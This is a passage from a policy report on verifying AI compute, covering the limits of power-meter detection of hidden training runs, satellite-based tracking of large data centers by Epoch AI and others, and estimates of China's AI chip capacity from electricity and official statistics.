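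Even a reliable detection would not show the size of a run. In principle, total energy should limit how much computing a site has done, since every operation uses some. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, work out how tight that limit is. The meter shows only the total:

Total energy = declared operations × energy per declared operation + hidden operations × energy per hidden operation + overhead

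The energy per operation depends on the number format, the voltage and the values being multiplied, none of which a power meter measures. Suppose an inspector knows the overhead exactly but can estimate the energy per declared operation only to within a range of 20%. If the declared work uses the least energy in that range, the operator could use the difference for hidden work. If each hidden operation used half as much energy as a declared one, the number of hidden operations could reach 40% of the number declared.

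From measurements on A100 GPUs, Kimpson and colleagues calculate that, in the worst case, a power recording can't rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the machine's full capacity in the declared format. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work may use a faster format. This is a cautious upper limit, but they also found a schedule that would hide at least 41%. An inspector with much more access, including the ability to rerun the declared work under known conditions, could lower the limit to about 6%.

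### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, most chips run inference to generate attempts at tasks, so their power draw should look much like that of chips serving users. An inspector could therefore mistake a training site for one that serves users, even if a detector correctly labelled every chip as running training or inference.

Reinforcement learning took just over two thirds of the chip time in the two main stages of training Reflection AI's Beam. If nine tenths of that went to generating text (the real share may differ), about 62% of the two stages' chip time would look like inference in power readings.

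Beam's pretraining would still have produced about three weeks of the power fluctuations typical of training, which is ample time for a meter to detect them. A developer who improved an existing model only through reinforcement learning would be harder to catch. An agreement that banned new training but let companies keep serving their current models would have to address this case, because the same chips could run reinforcement learning or serve models with a similar power draw.

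None of the detection studies appears to have tested reinforcement learning. Gargiulo and Kulp trained their models in three ways, none of them reinforcement learning, and Rahman and Tajdari's breakdown of their 867 training runs has no category for it. Kimpson and colleagues simulated a large synchronized run. They suspect that inference in large offline batches may also have a training-like power cycle, and reinforcement learning generates its attempts in much the same way. A power meter might therefore flag reinforcement learning, but it would then also flag a company summarizing millions of documents overnight. Network traffic may be a better clue, because reinforcement learning needs regular fresh copies of the model and a service that runs a fixed model does not.

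## How independent analysts track large AI data centers

Private analysts can't install power meters at data centers, so they rely on outside evidence. Epoch AI, the source of most of the site figures so far in this report, publishes an open database. The research firm SemiAnalysis sells a much larger one, and the Federation of American Scientists has tested how well analysts can track construction with satellite images.

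### From a tip to an estimate

Epoch AI often learns of sites from company announcements, news, social media and other databases. After The New York Times alerted it to Amazon's data centers in Mississippi, some of them in Madison County, its analysts scanned images of the county and found buildings on a large area of newly cleared land. They recognised the design from an Amazon site in Indiana. The analysts also found Amazon and Microsoft sites while searching a business park in New Albany, Ohio, for part of Meta's Prometheus data center.

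From above, a data center looks much like a warehouse or factory. Epoch AI looks for a combination of cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and a substation. The Federation of American Scientists says that a large building with only trucks and loading areas around its edges is probably a warehouse. If Epoch AI can't determine the location from images, it uses AI tools to search for a document with a more precise address, such as a permit.

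Analysts next work out when each part of the site was built. The European Sentinel-2 satellite provides free, frequent images at ten metres per pixel, sharp enough to show land clearing and new roofs. To count cooling units, Epoch AI buys existing images at 30 centimetres per pixel or better, or pays for a satellite to take new ones. A recent sharp image can cost hundreds to several thousand dollars, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Epoch AI then searches local permit databases and sometimes uses drone footage to identify equipment or check whether a building is running. Finally, it applies its cooling and chip models and compares the results with any company statements.

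Epoch AI's record of Colossus 2 shows how it combines evidence. Land clearing began in February 2025. An image from 8 September showed 121 chillers, enough for about 200 MW, but Epoch AI still counted the site's capacity as zero because the gas turbines across the state border in Mississippi weren't fully connected. By 19 October the turbines looked connected, and it recorded 239 MW of IT power. In January 2026 a new cooling array looked almost complete, but Epoch AI didn't raise its estimate until April, when the array was running and it recorded 490 MW. The estimate rose to 946 MW in June. The images mostly determined when each stage began, and the sizes came from the company's stock-market filing.

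### Open and commercial trackers

The three groups use similar evidence but differ in how many sites they cover and how much they publish.

| | Epoch AI | SemiAnalysis | Federation of American Scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | 99 AI sites, mostly in the United States | About 5,000 data centers worldwide | Two sites, studied closely |
| Evidence | Images, permits, company statements, some drone footage | Images, permits, property records, power use, freedom-of-information requests | Images, compared with press releases, permits and utility statements |
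| Access | Free to download and reuse | Paying customers | Free report |
| Main output | Dated estimates of power, computing capacity and cost | Forecasts and business intelligence | Construction timelines and a guide to identifying equipment |

According to Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* (2026), SemiAnalysis uses computer vision to monitor satellite images faster. Its customers base business decisions on its estimates and so have good reason to notice bad ones, which gives the firm a strong incentive to be accurate. It has an equally strong incentive to keep its evidence private, so an outsider who sees one of its rankings usually can't tell which permit or photograph supports a figure.

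Epoch AI's estimates are easier to check because it publishes its methods, calculations for individual sites and a log of corrections. Its *AI data centers* (2026) lets anyone reuse the data with credit and gives an address for questions. Epoch AI has commercial interests because it also sells custom research and advice, but others can find mistakes in public data much more easily.

The Federation of American Scientists' study isn't a fully independent check on Epoch AI, because its author had worked on Epoch AI's project. It responds to Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who argued in late 2024 that satellite images reveal little about the number, type or power use of the chips. According to the study, images can't show the chips, but they can verify construction and support broad estimates of capacity. Images taken before the roof goes on may show how the operator plans to arrange the racks.

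According to the study, analysts also probably can't find data centers from images without already knowing where to look. Epoch AI's search in Mississippi is consistent with this, since a news report had already narrowed the search to certain counties.

### How much of the world's AI computing is covered

Epoch AI measures its coverage by dividing the computing capacity at the sites it tracks by an estimate of the capacity of all AI chips in use. For the end of March 2026, it divided 5.2 million H100 equivalents at those sites by the 20.2 million that manufacturers had sold by the end of 2025, which gave 26%. The three-month gap allows time for installation.

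At its launch in November 2025, the database covered 13 American sites with about 15% of the world's AI computing capacity, according to Epoch AI. By 16 September 2026, it covered 86 sites with 44% of the world's capacity, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. On 3 December, the estimated share was 46%, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%. The capacity outside the database could therefore be anywhere from about a quarter to more than twice the capacity in it.

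Coverage rose only two percentage points from September to December, although the database gained more than a dozen sites. The world's stock of chips was also growing, and the sites Epoch AI added later were probably smaller than the early ones.

At the end of November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the 99 sites it tracked had a combined IT power of 15.7 GW. The five largest accounted for 28%.

| Site | IT power | Computing capacity |
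|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 H100e |
| New Carlisle (Amazon, for Anthropic) | 1,037 MW | 818,000 H100e |
| Stargate Abilene | 824 MW | 1,019,000 H100e |
| Meta Prometheus | 676 MW | 770,000 H100e |
| Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta | 636 MW | 769,000 H100e |

Only days earlier, Epoch AI had ranked New Carlisle first by power, with Colossus 2 still at 946 MW, and had left Prometheus out of the top five. Rankings from this database can change within days, so they need a date.

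### Why computing records grow faster than power records

In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the IT power of the largest AI data center had doubled every ten months (90% interval 8 to 13 months) since mid-2024, a growth rate of 2.3 times a year. In June, it had estimated that the record for computing capacity had doubled every seven months since August 2024, a growth rate of 3.3 times a year.

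The difference comes mainly from better chips. Computing capacity is power multiplied by computing speed per watt, so speed per watt at the record sites must have grown by the ratio of the two rates:

3.3 ÷ 2.3 ≈ 1.4

This matches the gain of about 40% a year that Epoch AI found for leading chips. The match isn't independent evidence of that gain, because most of the computing figures come from the power figures.

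The site with the most power is sometimes not the one with the most computing capacity. Abilene has a fifth less power than New Carlisle but a quarter more computing capacity, because its Nvidia chips do more 8-bit arithmetic per watt than the Amazon Trainium2 chips at New Carlisle.

Both trends rest on little data. The power trend uses six records, and in two of them New Carlisle beat its own previous record. When Epoch AI varied the dates and power figures within their likely errors, estimated power growth ranged from 1.5 to 2.9 times a year. A similar exercise for computing capacity gave 2.3 to 5.1 times a year. The ranges overlap, so the size of the gap is uncertain, though better chips are a good reason to expect computing capacity to grow faster than power.

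Growth in power may also be slowing. The three sites that Epoch AI expects to set power records in 2028 have about half the power the trend predicts. With the projected sites included, growth after mid-2026 falls to 1.5 times a year, a doubling every 20 months. Epoch AI calls this weak evidence because it might be missing a site and some projections will be wrong.

The computing trend also depends on a few large projects. In June, Epoch AI expected computing records to return to trend in late 2027 and early 2028, when Meta's Hyperion and a site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, were due. In October it cut its projection for Cedar Rapids by 39%, to about 2.25 million H100e, and it now expects older B300 chips to fill part of the site, according to its *AI data centers updates*.

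### Which site reached 1 GW first

Epoch AI's data put New Carlisle first, but SemiAnalysis ranked it fourth among the largest AI data centers at the start of 2026. Two groups of Google sites, one around Omaha and one around Columbus, Ohio, ranked higher. Data Center Richness reports that SemiAnalysis credited the Columbus group with more than 1 GW, about 500 MW of it for AI.

Much of this disagreement is about what counts as one site. SemiAnalysis added up campuses that fast networks can join for training, and it included ordinary cloud computing. Epoch AI counts only buildings with AI hardware and generally groups them if they are less than 10 km apart. Its estimates for Google's New Albany and Columbus sites in October 2025 add up to 555 MW, fairly close to SemiAnalysis's 500 MW, so the two trackers may have assessed the buildings themselves similarly. SemiAnalysis's grouping is more useful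 for estimating the largest model Google could train, provided the links are fast enough.

The date a data center reaches 1 GW also depends on whether analysts count IT power or facility power. Epoch AI estimates that New Carlisle reached 910 MW of IT power on 23 March 2026. At a peak PUE of 1.2, that is about 1.09 GW of facility power. Its IT power didn't pass 1 GW until October.

Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* (2026) also dates New Carlisle's first gigawatt to March, based on Cleanview's own satellite analysis. It reports that New Carlisle then had five times Abilene's capacity. Epoch AI's IT power figures for that month, 910 MW for New Carlisle and 211 MW for Abilene, give a ratio of 4.3. Cleanview's ratio would fit Epoch AI's figures better if Cleanview had compared New Carlisle's facility power with Abilene's IT power.

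### When images contradict a company

The clearest public case of images contradicting a company's schedule is in Ajman, United Arab Emirates. In October 2024 the developer Khazna announced a 100 MW data center there with 20 halls. It said it had broken ground and that the site would be operating by the third quarter of 2025.

The Federation of American Scientists compared Khazna's announcements with free images of the site. The first claim was accurate, since a Sentinel-2 satellite image from the day before the announcement showed disturbed ground and the outline of the site. On 21 April 2025 Khazna said that the steel structures were complete, but an image from 3 April showed unfinished foundations. The steel frame was only nearing completion in August, when bare foundation was still visible at the eastern end.

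The study acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something narrower by "steel structures". But in the same April announcement, the company also moved the completion date for the first phase to December 2026. The study calls this date much more realistic, because most data centers take 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning. An analyst who had relied on the first announcement would have expected a working data center more than a year too early.

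### How Epoch AI's projections turned out

Epoch AI's own early projections were also too optimistic about dates. In November 2025, it named five sites that would probably reach 1 GW of facility power in 2026. The table compares those dates with its later estimates, after converting IT power to facility power with a peak PUE of 1.2 for New Carlisle, 1.4 for Colossus 2, 1.43 for Abilene, and a range of 1.2 to 1.4 for the other two.

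| Site | Projected date for 1 GW | Later estimate of facility power | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | January 2026 | 0.75 GW in February, 1.09 GW on 23 March | About 2 months |
| Colossus 2 | February 2026 | 0.69 GW in April, 1.32 GW in mid-June | About 4 months |
| Microsoft Fayetteville (now Fairwater Atlanta) | March 2026, "borderline" | 0.76 to 0.89 GW in late November | At least 8 months |
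| Meta Prometheus | May 2026 | 0.81 to 0.95 GW in late November | At least 6 months |
| Stargate Abilene | July 2026 | 0.88 GW in late October, 1.18 GW on 1 November | About 4 months |

All five were late. Epoch AI expects most of its dates to be within six months of the true ones, so delays of two or four months aren't surprising on their own. But if each projection were equally likely to be early or late, independently of the others, all five would be late only about 3% of the time. Delays aren't fully independent, since shortages of equipment or workers can affect every developer at once, but the result still suggests that the projections were biased toward early dates.

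Epoch AI's dates for data center milestones are likely to be early. In its analysis of construction speeds, Epoch AI says that each milestone is the earliest point at which it expects a site to have reached a threshold. Permits and company plans have the same bias. Cleanview reports that building permits gave March 2026 as the finish date for Abilene's third and fourth buildings, but that they still weren't online in June.

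Epoch AI's *Changelog* records that it pushed back its dates for Abilene after a post by Oracle in April 2026 implied that only 200 MW was operating, about the IT power of two buildings. Epoch AI moved the date for the third and fourth buildings from 1 April to late May, and the date for the last two from July to November. Its *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* still gives the November date. Cleanview's account suggests that the May date may have been too early.

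The projections of size were more accurate. Epoch AI forecast that Colossus 2 would be the most powerful AI data center of 2026, with 1.4 million H100e, and in late November it estimated 1.475 million. The site took about fifteen and a half months from land clearing to pass 1 GW, rather than the twelve xAI had planned.

This is mostly a comparison of Epoch AI's forecasts with its own later estimates, so an error shared by both could go unnoticed. For New Carlisle, Cleanview's date is a separate check. Records of the electricity each site used would be better evidence for the others.

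### What the trackers miss

Epoch AI lists a US site only if it expects the site to have at least about 100 MW of IT power at full size, and it acknowledges that smaller sites could add up to a lot of computing. It also mostly leaves out data centers that opened before 2024, so it could miss an older building that the owner has refilled with new chips. It is more confident about the largest sites, and thinks there are unlikely to be many larger than the ones it has found.

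In much of the world, governments don't publish permits, so analysts can see a site only once construction starts, and clouds can hide it from satellites for long periods. Epoch AI uses a lower size threshold outside the United States to balance its coverage, but says it may still have missed a record-holding site abroad. Estimates in such places can also change sharply. In November 2026, Epoch AI cut its estimate of a Huawei site's computing capacity by 45%, mainly because it changed its assumption about which chips the site used. Its estimate of the site's power barely changed.

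Images of a data center may not show which company uses it. Anthropic agreed in May 2026 to use all the capacity of Colossus 1, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*, but an image taken the next day would not have shown the change. The planned user can also change during construction. OpenAI pulled out of an expansion at Abilene after work had begun, according to Epoch AI, whose data now list Microsoft as the user. Epoch AI lists Meta as both owner and user of Cedar Rapids but marks both entries "speculative".

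Epoch AI's most precise figures often come from the operators. Its estimates for Colossus 2 follow SpaceXAI's filing, and Elon Musk's posts helped date the first stage. The site's cooling and generating equipment broadly matched the filing. Epoch AI can't make the same check at New Carlisle, the second-largest site, because it has no external cooling equipment. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* bases its estimate on satellite images, regulatory filings, chip efficiency and other organisations' reporting.

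Analysts sometimes need an insider to correct their estimates. In April 2026 Epoch AI removed six buildings from its estimate for Meta Prometheus after an industry expert familiar with the project told it that five of them were not the ones Meta had refitted with AI chips. The buildings were easy to see in satellite images, but the images couldn't show which of them held the chips.

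## Estimating China's AI training compute from electricity and data-center statistics

Most of the sites that Epoch AI tracks are in the United States, so an estimate of China's total AI computing has to start from broader evidence. Chinese agencies publish national figures for data-center electricity use, rack counts, and the capacity of "intelligent computing", the official term for computing meant for AI. An analyst can convert any of these into a rough number of chips and compare the result with data on individual sites and chip sales.

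### From national electricity use to chips

China's data centers used about 170 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025. *China has 42 intelligent computing clusters with 10,000-card scale* (Global Times, 2026) attributes this figure to a National Energy Administration report, and *报告显示：我国算力全链条绿色化成效初显* (Wang and An, 2026) attributes the same figure to the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute. China used 10,368 TWh in total that year (China Information News, 2026), so data centers accounted for about 1.6%.

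The sources agree less about growth. Wang and An report an increase of about 30% from 2024, while *广东算力半年用电猛增21%，全国算力耗电年均新增将超千亿度* (Lin, 2026) gives 18.1%. The 2024 total would be 131 TWh at the first rate and 144 TWh at the second.

Forecasts are further apart. Lin reports that the China Electricity Council, an industry association, expects computing in China to use about 800 TWh in 2030, 4.7 times as much as in 2025. The International Energy Agency expects the world's data centers to use nearly twice as much electricity in 2030 as in 2025, according to Global Times. Both forecasts can be right only if China's share of the world total rises steeply or the council counts more kinds of facility than the agency does.

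Using 170 TWh in a year means drawing an average of 19.4 GW. Much of that goes to sites too small to host a large training run. Lin reports that 309 data centers in Guangdong province used 5.97 TWh in the first half of 2026, an average of 4.4 MW each. Even if a site of that size ran nothing but AI, it could power only a few thousand H100s.

No Chinese agency appears to publish the share of this electricity that goes to AI. If AI caused all the growth in 2025, its use rose by 26 to 39 TWh, or 15 to 23% of the year's total, on top of whatever it already used in 2024. But some of the growth was probably ordinary cloud computing. The table below assumes a share of 15 to 40%, which is a judgement.

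| Step | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI share of 19.4 GW | 15% | 25% | 40% |
| Average AI power, whole facilities | 2.9 GW | 4.9 GW | 7.8 GW |
| Average IT power, at a PUE of 1.34 | 2.2 GW | 3.6 GW | 5.8 GW |
| Average draw as a share of capacity | 80% | 70% | 60% |
| IT capacity | 2.7 GW | 5.2 GW | 9.7 GW |
| H100e per MW | 300 | 480 | 700 |
| Chips | 0.8 million H100e | 2.5 million H100e | 6.8 million H100e |
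| Peak 8-bit speed | 1.6 × 10^21 FLOP/s | 4.9 × 10^21 FLOP/s | 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP/s |

The PUE is the official average for China's largest facilities, as reported in Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026). The middle value for H100e per megawatt is the ratio at Huawei's Horinger campus, and the high value is roughly the ratio at a site full of H100s.

The errors are unlikely to all point the same way. Combining them as independent factors gives a range of about 1.3 to 4.8 million H100e. More than half of this uncertainty comes from the AI share and most of the rest from the type of chip, while average draw adds very little.

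### What the official exaFLOPS figures count

The official capacity figures are already in operations per second, so they seem to make this conversion unnecessary. They are reported in petaFLOPS (PFLOPS, 10^15 FLOP/s) or exaFLOPS (EFLOPS, 10^18 FLOP/s), so 1.59 million PFLOPS equals 1,590 EFLOPS.

Several bodies publish figures for China's intelligent computing capacity. Tao's *China's AI compute centers* (2025) cites 788 EFLOPS for June 2025 from an industry conference, and the head of the National Data Administration gave 780 EFLOPS that August, according to Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing capacity ranks second globally* (2025). Global Times reports the administration's figure for the end of 2025. A vice minister of industry gave the next figure, according to Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *China's Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (2026), and Wang and An report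 CAICT's figure for June 2026.

| Date | Intelligent computing capacity | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 788 EFLOPS | Industry conference |
| End of 2025 | 1,590 EFLOPS | National Data Administration |
| End of March 2026 | 1,882 EFLOPS | Ministry of industry |
| End of June 2026 | 2,185 EFLOPS | CAICT |

Most reports leave out the numerical precision. Tao gives it for June 2025 as FP16. An H100 does about 0.99 × 10^15 FLOP/s in FP16 but only about 0.067 × 10^15 in FP32. The 1,590 EFLOPS could therefore stand for very different numbers of chips:

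| If the 1,590 EFLOPS are | H100s needed |
|---|---|
| 8-bit | 0.8 million |
| 16-bit | 1.6 million |
| 32-bit | 24 million |

The 32-bit reading can't be right, since manufacturers had sold the equivalent of only about 20 million H100s worldwide by then. FP16 is the natural reading, assuming the agencies kept the precision of the June figure.

Other official figures do use FP32. Hanso (2025) reports that a national program to build data centers in the west of the country aimed for a total of 300 EFLOPS in FP32 in 2025. H100s with 1,590 EFLOPS in FP16 would have only about 108 in FP32, so comparing the 1,590 figure directly with this target would wrongly suggest that China had reached about five times its goal.

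The series also grew faster than chip supply can easily explain. It doubled in the second half of 2025, an increase of 802 EFLOPS, or about 810,000 H100s at 16 bits. SemiAnalysis put Huawei's output for all of 2025 at 805,000 Ascend accelerators, including 653,000 of the newer 910C, which together equal about 550,000 H100s. Other Chinese chipmakers and smugglers supplied more, but probably not enough to make up the difference in six months. The market research firm IDC had projected 1,037 EFLOPS for the end of the year, according to Tao, and the official figure was 53% higher. The most likely explanation is that the agencies began counting facilities they had missed before.

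Later figures are also uneven, so the change from one to the next is a poor measure of how fast China is installing chips. DoNews' *全国互联网数据服务业用电量超600亿千瓦时* (2026), a machine-written news brief, gives 2,450 EFLOPS for the end of July, which would mean that China added almost as much in one month as in the previous quarter. Four months later, the headline figure in CNFOL's *算力服务行业：全国智算规模超250万PFLOPS 千亿级市场竞争重心向大模型升级* (2026) was still only "over" 2,500 EFLOPS.

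All of these totals count equipment at its peak speed and don't show how much of it the state can monitor or use. In December 2025 the state's monitoring system covered 857 EFLOPS and could schedule work on 96 EFLOPS, according to *我国建成高质量数据集超10万个,规模超890PB* (Gao, 2025). Those figures are 54% and 6% of the capacity announced for the end of the year.

### Racks and clusters

China also counts "standard racks", of which 13.73 million were in operation at the end of 2025. Lin quotes an official at the grid company in Shaoguan, a data center hub in Guangdong, who said that every 10,000 standard racks add about 25 MW of load. That is 2.5 kW a rack, so the national total corresponds to about 34 GW. Average power consumption was 57% of that.

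Rack counts are misleading because power per rack varies widely. One Nvidia GB200 rack uses roughly 137 kW, as much as 55 standard racks. A site with 1,000 GB200 racks could be a frontier training cluster, while a site with 1,000 standard racks could power fewer than 2,000 H100s.

The count of large clusters has a similar weakness. Both Global Times and Wang and An report that China had built 42 clusters of 10,000 accelerator cards. But 10,000 of Huawei's older 910B chips amount to only about 3,400 H100e. Together the 42 clusters might hold 140,000 H100e or more, depending on the cards and on how many clusters are well above the threshold. More than 80% of the intelligent computing capacity is in eight designated hub regions, so analysts can start looking for the largest sites there.

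### Horinger

One of those hubs is in Inner Mongolia, where Huawei runs its Horinger campus outside Hohhot. Epoch AI published a report on the campus in November 2026, and the Spanish technology site Xataka has summarized the evidence. Four buildings have the dense cooling that AI servers need, and three of them are running.

| Horinger, four buildings | MW |
|---|---|
| Cooling capacity | 286 |
| Substation | 304 |
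| Backup generators | 230 |
| IT power, Epoch AI's estimate | 216 |

The figures are reasonably consistent. Cooling capacity is 1.32 times the estimated IT power, which is within the expected range. With a peak PUE of 1.4, the four buildings would need 302 MW, almost exactly what the substation can supply. That match may be partly coincidence, since some of the substation's capacity is probably spare. The generators could power the servers, but not all the cooling as well on a hot day.

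Epoch AI dates the start of each building from images, in which the spinning fans on the cooling towers appear as colored smears. The images show Building 1 running by June 2025, Building 4 by May 2026 and Building 5 by August. Computing capacity rose from 19,000 to 81,000 H100e in those 14 months. For Building 2, Epoch AI used a local government notice that the developer had filed for completion in September. It added three months for installing servers, so it expects the building to open in late December.

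According to Xataka, Epoch AI estimated about 105,000 910C chips and 8,000 910B chips using its usual method of inferring chip counts from sales. The three buildings in operation have 170 MW of IT power, or about 1.5 kW for each of the 113,000 chips.

Epoch AI applied the district's 76% rack occupancy to every building, although Huawei's own buildings could be fuller or emptier. If all their racks were full, the campus would have about 107,000 H100e.

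At 81,000 H100e, Horinger had 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, by Epoch AI's estimate, and 18% of its IT power. Epoch AI raised its figure for Colossus 2 later that month, which reduced Horinger's share of computing capacity to 5.5%. In a comparison of training speeds, Horinger's share would be under 4% even of the earlier Colossus 2 figure, because users of the 910C would have to train in FP16 while SpaceXAI can use FP8.

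A site this size could still train a large model. Its 16-bit peak is about 8 × 10^19 FLOP/s. If all its chips trained one model for 90 days at 23% utilization, they would do about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP, a bit more than a quarter of the estimate for Grok 4. In nine months they would do about 4 × 10^26 FLOP. Both figures assume that the network joins buildings in separate zones of the campus and that Ascend chips run as efficiently as Nvidia's in a long run. Few outsiders have been able to test the assumption about efficiency.

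### Ulanqab

The data center company VNET has a larger AI campus than Horinger, also in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) puts it at 221 MW of IT power and 123,000 H100e, about 1.5 times Horinger's total. That would be equivalent to around 160,000 Ascend 910C chips. Epoch AI projects that the campus will reach 700 MW and 388,000 H100e in the third quarter of 2027, and VNET plans 10 GW across three groups of sites by 2036.

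The evidence for Ulanqab is weaker than for Horinger. Epoch AI's timeline records no spinning fans or vapor to show that the buildings are running. Epoch AI assumed that each building started three months after construction ended, and its latest sharp image is from May 2026. At Horinger, Building 4 still seemed not to be fully running in March 2026, more than a year after its structure was complete, apart from a few cooling towers. With a similar delay at Ulanqab, the 123,000 H100e would include some capacity that is not yet running.

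VNET has described the campus as designed for large language models and as handling requests related to training. Most operators disclose less than this, but VNET sells data-center capacity and so has a commercial interest in the description. Epoch AI lists ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, as the site's user and the owner of its chips, but marks both entries "speculative".

Together the two campuses have about 204,000 H100e. Even allowing for large errors, that is a small fraction of every national estimate, so most of China's AI chips must be at sites that analysts have studied less.

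### What a Chinese megawatt buys

Horinger has about 480 H100e per megawatt of IT power and Ulanqab about 560, compared with about 1,175 at Colossus 2. The gap between Horinger and Colossus 2 is nearly 2.5-fold, the same as the gap between Ascend chips and Nvidia's latest that Xataka cites from SemiAnalysis.

Huawei makes up for weaker chips by using more of them, which takes more power. According to SemiAnalysis, Huawei's CloudMatrix system joins 384 Ascend 910C chips into one unit that reaches 300 petaFLOPS at 16-bit precision, almost double Nvidia's GB200 rack. Each Ascend chip has only a third of the performance of an Nvidia chip, so Huawei uses five times as many, and the system needs roughly four times the power of the Nvidia rack. SMIC, which manufactures the chips, still uses an older process of around 7 nanometres because export controls keep the best chipmaking tools out of China.

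The 2.5-fold figure applies to Nvidia's 2024 and 2025 chips. A rack of Rubin GPUs does about 7.4 times as much 8-bit arithmetic per megawatt as Horinger's chips, and 3.4 times as much at 16 bits. An analyst who applies a single discount to Chinese megawatts will need to revise it with each new generation of Chinese or US chips.

Higher electricity use is a disadvantage that data centers in Inner Mongolia can afford. Zheng and Mou, in *从“中国云谷”迈向“世界算谷”*, write that electricity costs in Hohhot, the regional capital, are among the lowest in China and that data centers there get more than 86% of their power from renewable sources. Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, rate China ahead of the G7 and its partners in energy but well behind in semiconductors and cloud infrastructure.

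The chip shortage limits how much of their available power developers can use. Tom's Hardware reports that Z.ai has a 1 GW data center built entirely on Chinese chips but has switched on only part of it. At Horinger's 1.5 kW per chip, using a full gigawatt of IT power would take about 665,000 Ascends, or four fifths of what Huawei shipped in 2025. Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, said in September 2026 that the company didn't have enough capacity "to even satisfy the demand in China", according to Tom's Hardware.

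Part of the bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory stacked beside an AI chip. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei in 2026, and expects the ratio to fall to 11 in 2028 as Chinese factories expand.

### Counting chips instead

ChinaTalk estimated China's AI computing capacity from sales records, company reports and accounts of smuggling. Its central figure is 2.8 million H100 equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million.

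| Source of chips | Estimate | 90% range | Uses electricity in China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 H100e | 395,000 to 570,000 | Yes |
| Smuggled imports | 452,000 H100e | 193,500 to 1,345,000 | Yes |
| Chinese chips | 904,000 H100e | 560,000 to 1,100,000 | Yes |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 H100e | 600,000 to 1,800,000 | No |

ChinaTalk's count of chips inside the country comes to about 1.8 million H100e. The official 1,590 EFLOPS, read as 16-bit, gives 1.6 million, and the electricity calculation gives 2.5 million with a wide range around it. The three estimates are within about 60% of one another, but the AI share in the electricity calculation was a guess, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Running that calculation backwards is more useful. At 480 H100e per megawatt, 1.8 million H100e would need about 3.8 GW of IT power and use around 31 TWh a year,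 or 18% of the electricity that China's data centers used in 2025. ChinaTalk's count is therefore compatible with an AI share near the bottom of the range.

ChinaTalk also made a separate estimate based on how much computing China's developers need to train and serve their models, and reached nearly the same 2.8 million. The two writers compared notes only after they had finished. Even so, ChinaTalk claims confidence only within an order of magnitude, because inputs such as the number of smuggled chips are uncertain. Its estimate of the chips smuggled in 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e after news broke of a plot by executives at the server maker Supermicro to sell $2.6 billion of Nvidia chips to China.

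Each source of chips distorts the electricity method differently. Most of the legally imported chips are H20s, which Nvidia weakened to comply with export rules. ChinaTalk counts about 1.5 million of them, which amount to only 224,000 H100e. At 400 watts a chip plus the usual overheads, they would need 1.0 to 1.2 GW. That is about 200 H100e per megawatt, less than half of Horinger's ratio. The H20 has fast memory and serves models well, so its power use is mostly evidence of inference.

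Smuggled Nvidia chips provide more computing capacity per megawatt than Ascends. Servers with the B200, the most popular smuggled model in 2025, give about 1,120 H100e per megawatt. A 100 MW building full of them would have 2.3 times the computing capacity of a similar building full of Ascends, and nobody could distinguish the two by their substations or chillers. ChinaTalk questions how many of these smuggled chips work in large clusters, since Nvidia won't service them.

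Chips rented abroad don't appear in Chinese electricity statistics. They are ChinaTalk's largest category and are mostly in Southeast Asia, where ByteDance uses a cluster that Oracle operates in the Malaysian state of Johor. ChinaTalk thinks developers probably can't use them for large training runs because of the delay in communicating with China. A reader commented that Chinese rules on sending user data abroad are a bigger obstacle. The reader seems to be right about the delay, because the chips in a training run exchange data with one another, not with the developer's office, so a run in Johor needs little from China beyond the code and the training data.

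### Why the statistics may overstate China's training ability

Much of the electricity used for AI goes to serving users. Wang and An report that China's models processed about 140 trillion tokens a day (1.6 billion a second) in March 2026, more than a thousand times as many as in early 2024. If the average model had 23 billion active parameters, like Reflection AI's Beam, and the chips ran at 10 to 20% of their 16-bit peak, this would take the equivalent of 380,000 to 770,000 H100s, or 21 to 42% of the AI chips in the country. The true figure could be lower, because software can reuse earlier work on repeated text, or higher if the popular models are larger.

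Some of the largest planned sites are also for inference. DeepSeek intends to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's 950DT chips at a site in Inner Mongolia that will eventually draw gigawatt-scale power. It has no current plans to train on them, according to TechNode (2026), which cites a Bloomberg report based on unnamed sources. The chips would provide about 80,000 H100e, as much as all of Horinger had in November, but would not add to DeepSeek's training compute unless its plans changed.

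The Ascend chips may be less useful for training than their peak speed suggests. Epoch AI describes the software for Chinese chips as buggy, poorly documented and unstable, and expects that for at least the next few years Chinese developers will prefer to train on Western chips when they can get them. Zheng and Mou, in a newspaper run by China's statistics bureau, write that Hohhot's data centers still need to use more of their computing capacity.

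China's AI chips are also spread out. The largest Chinese site that Epoch AI has documented holds about 7% of ChinaTalk's national total of 1.8 million H100e, and that total is not much more than the 1.475 million that Epoch AI estimates for Colossus 2 alone. The national total limits what all of China's developers can do together, but each training run has to fit into one site or a few linked ones. Tao cites a RAND estimate that the American advantage may be as much as tenfold in high-performance clusters, compared with roughly fivefold in total AI computing.

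### Why they may miss capacity

Annual electricity figures miss recent growth as well as the chips abroad. A chip switched on in November 2025 used electricity for only two months of that year. If capacity doubled in the second half of the year, as the official series indicates, the year's consumption reflects a much smaller stock of chips than was in place in December. Newer data suggest that growth has continued. DoNews reports that "internet data services", a narrower category than all computing facilities, used 60 TWh in the first seven months of 2026, over 40% more than a year earlier and more than in all of 2024.

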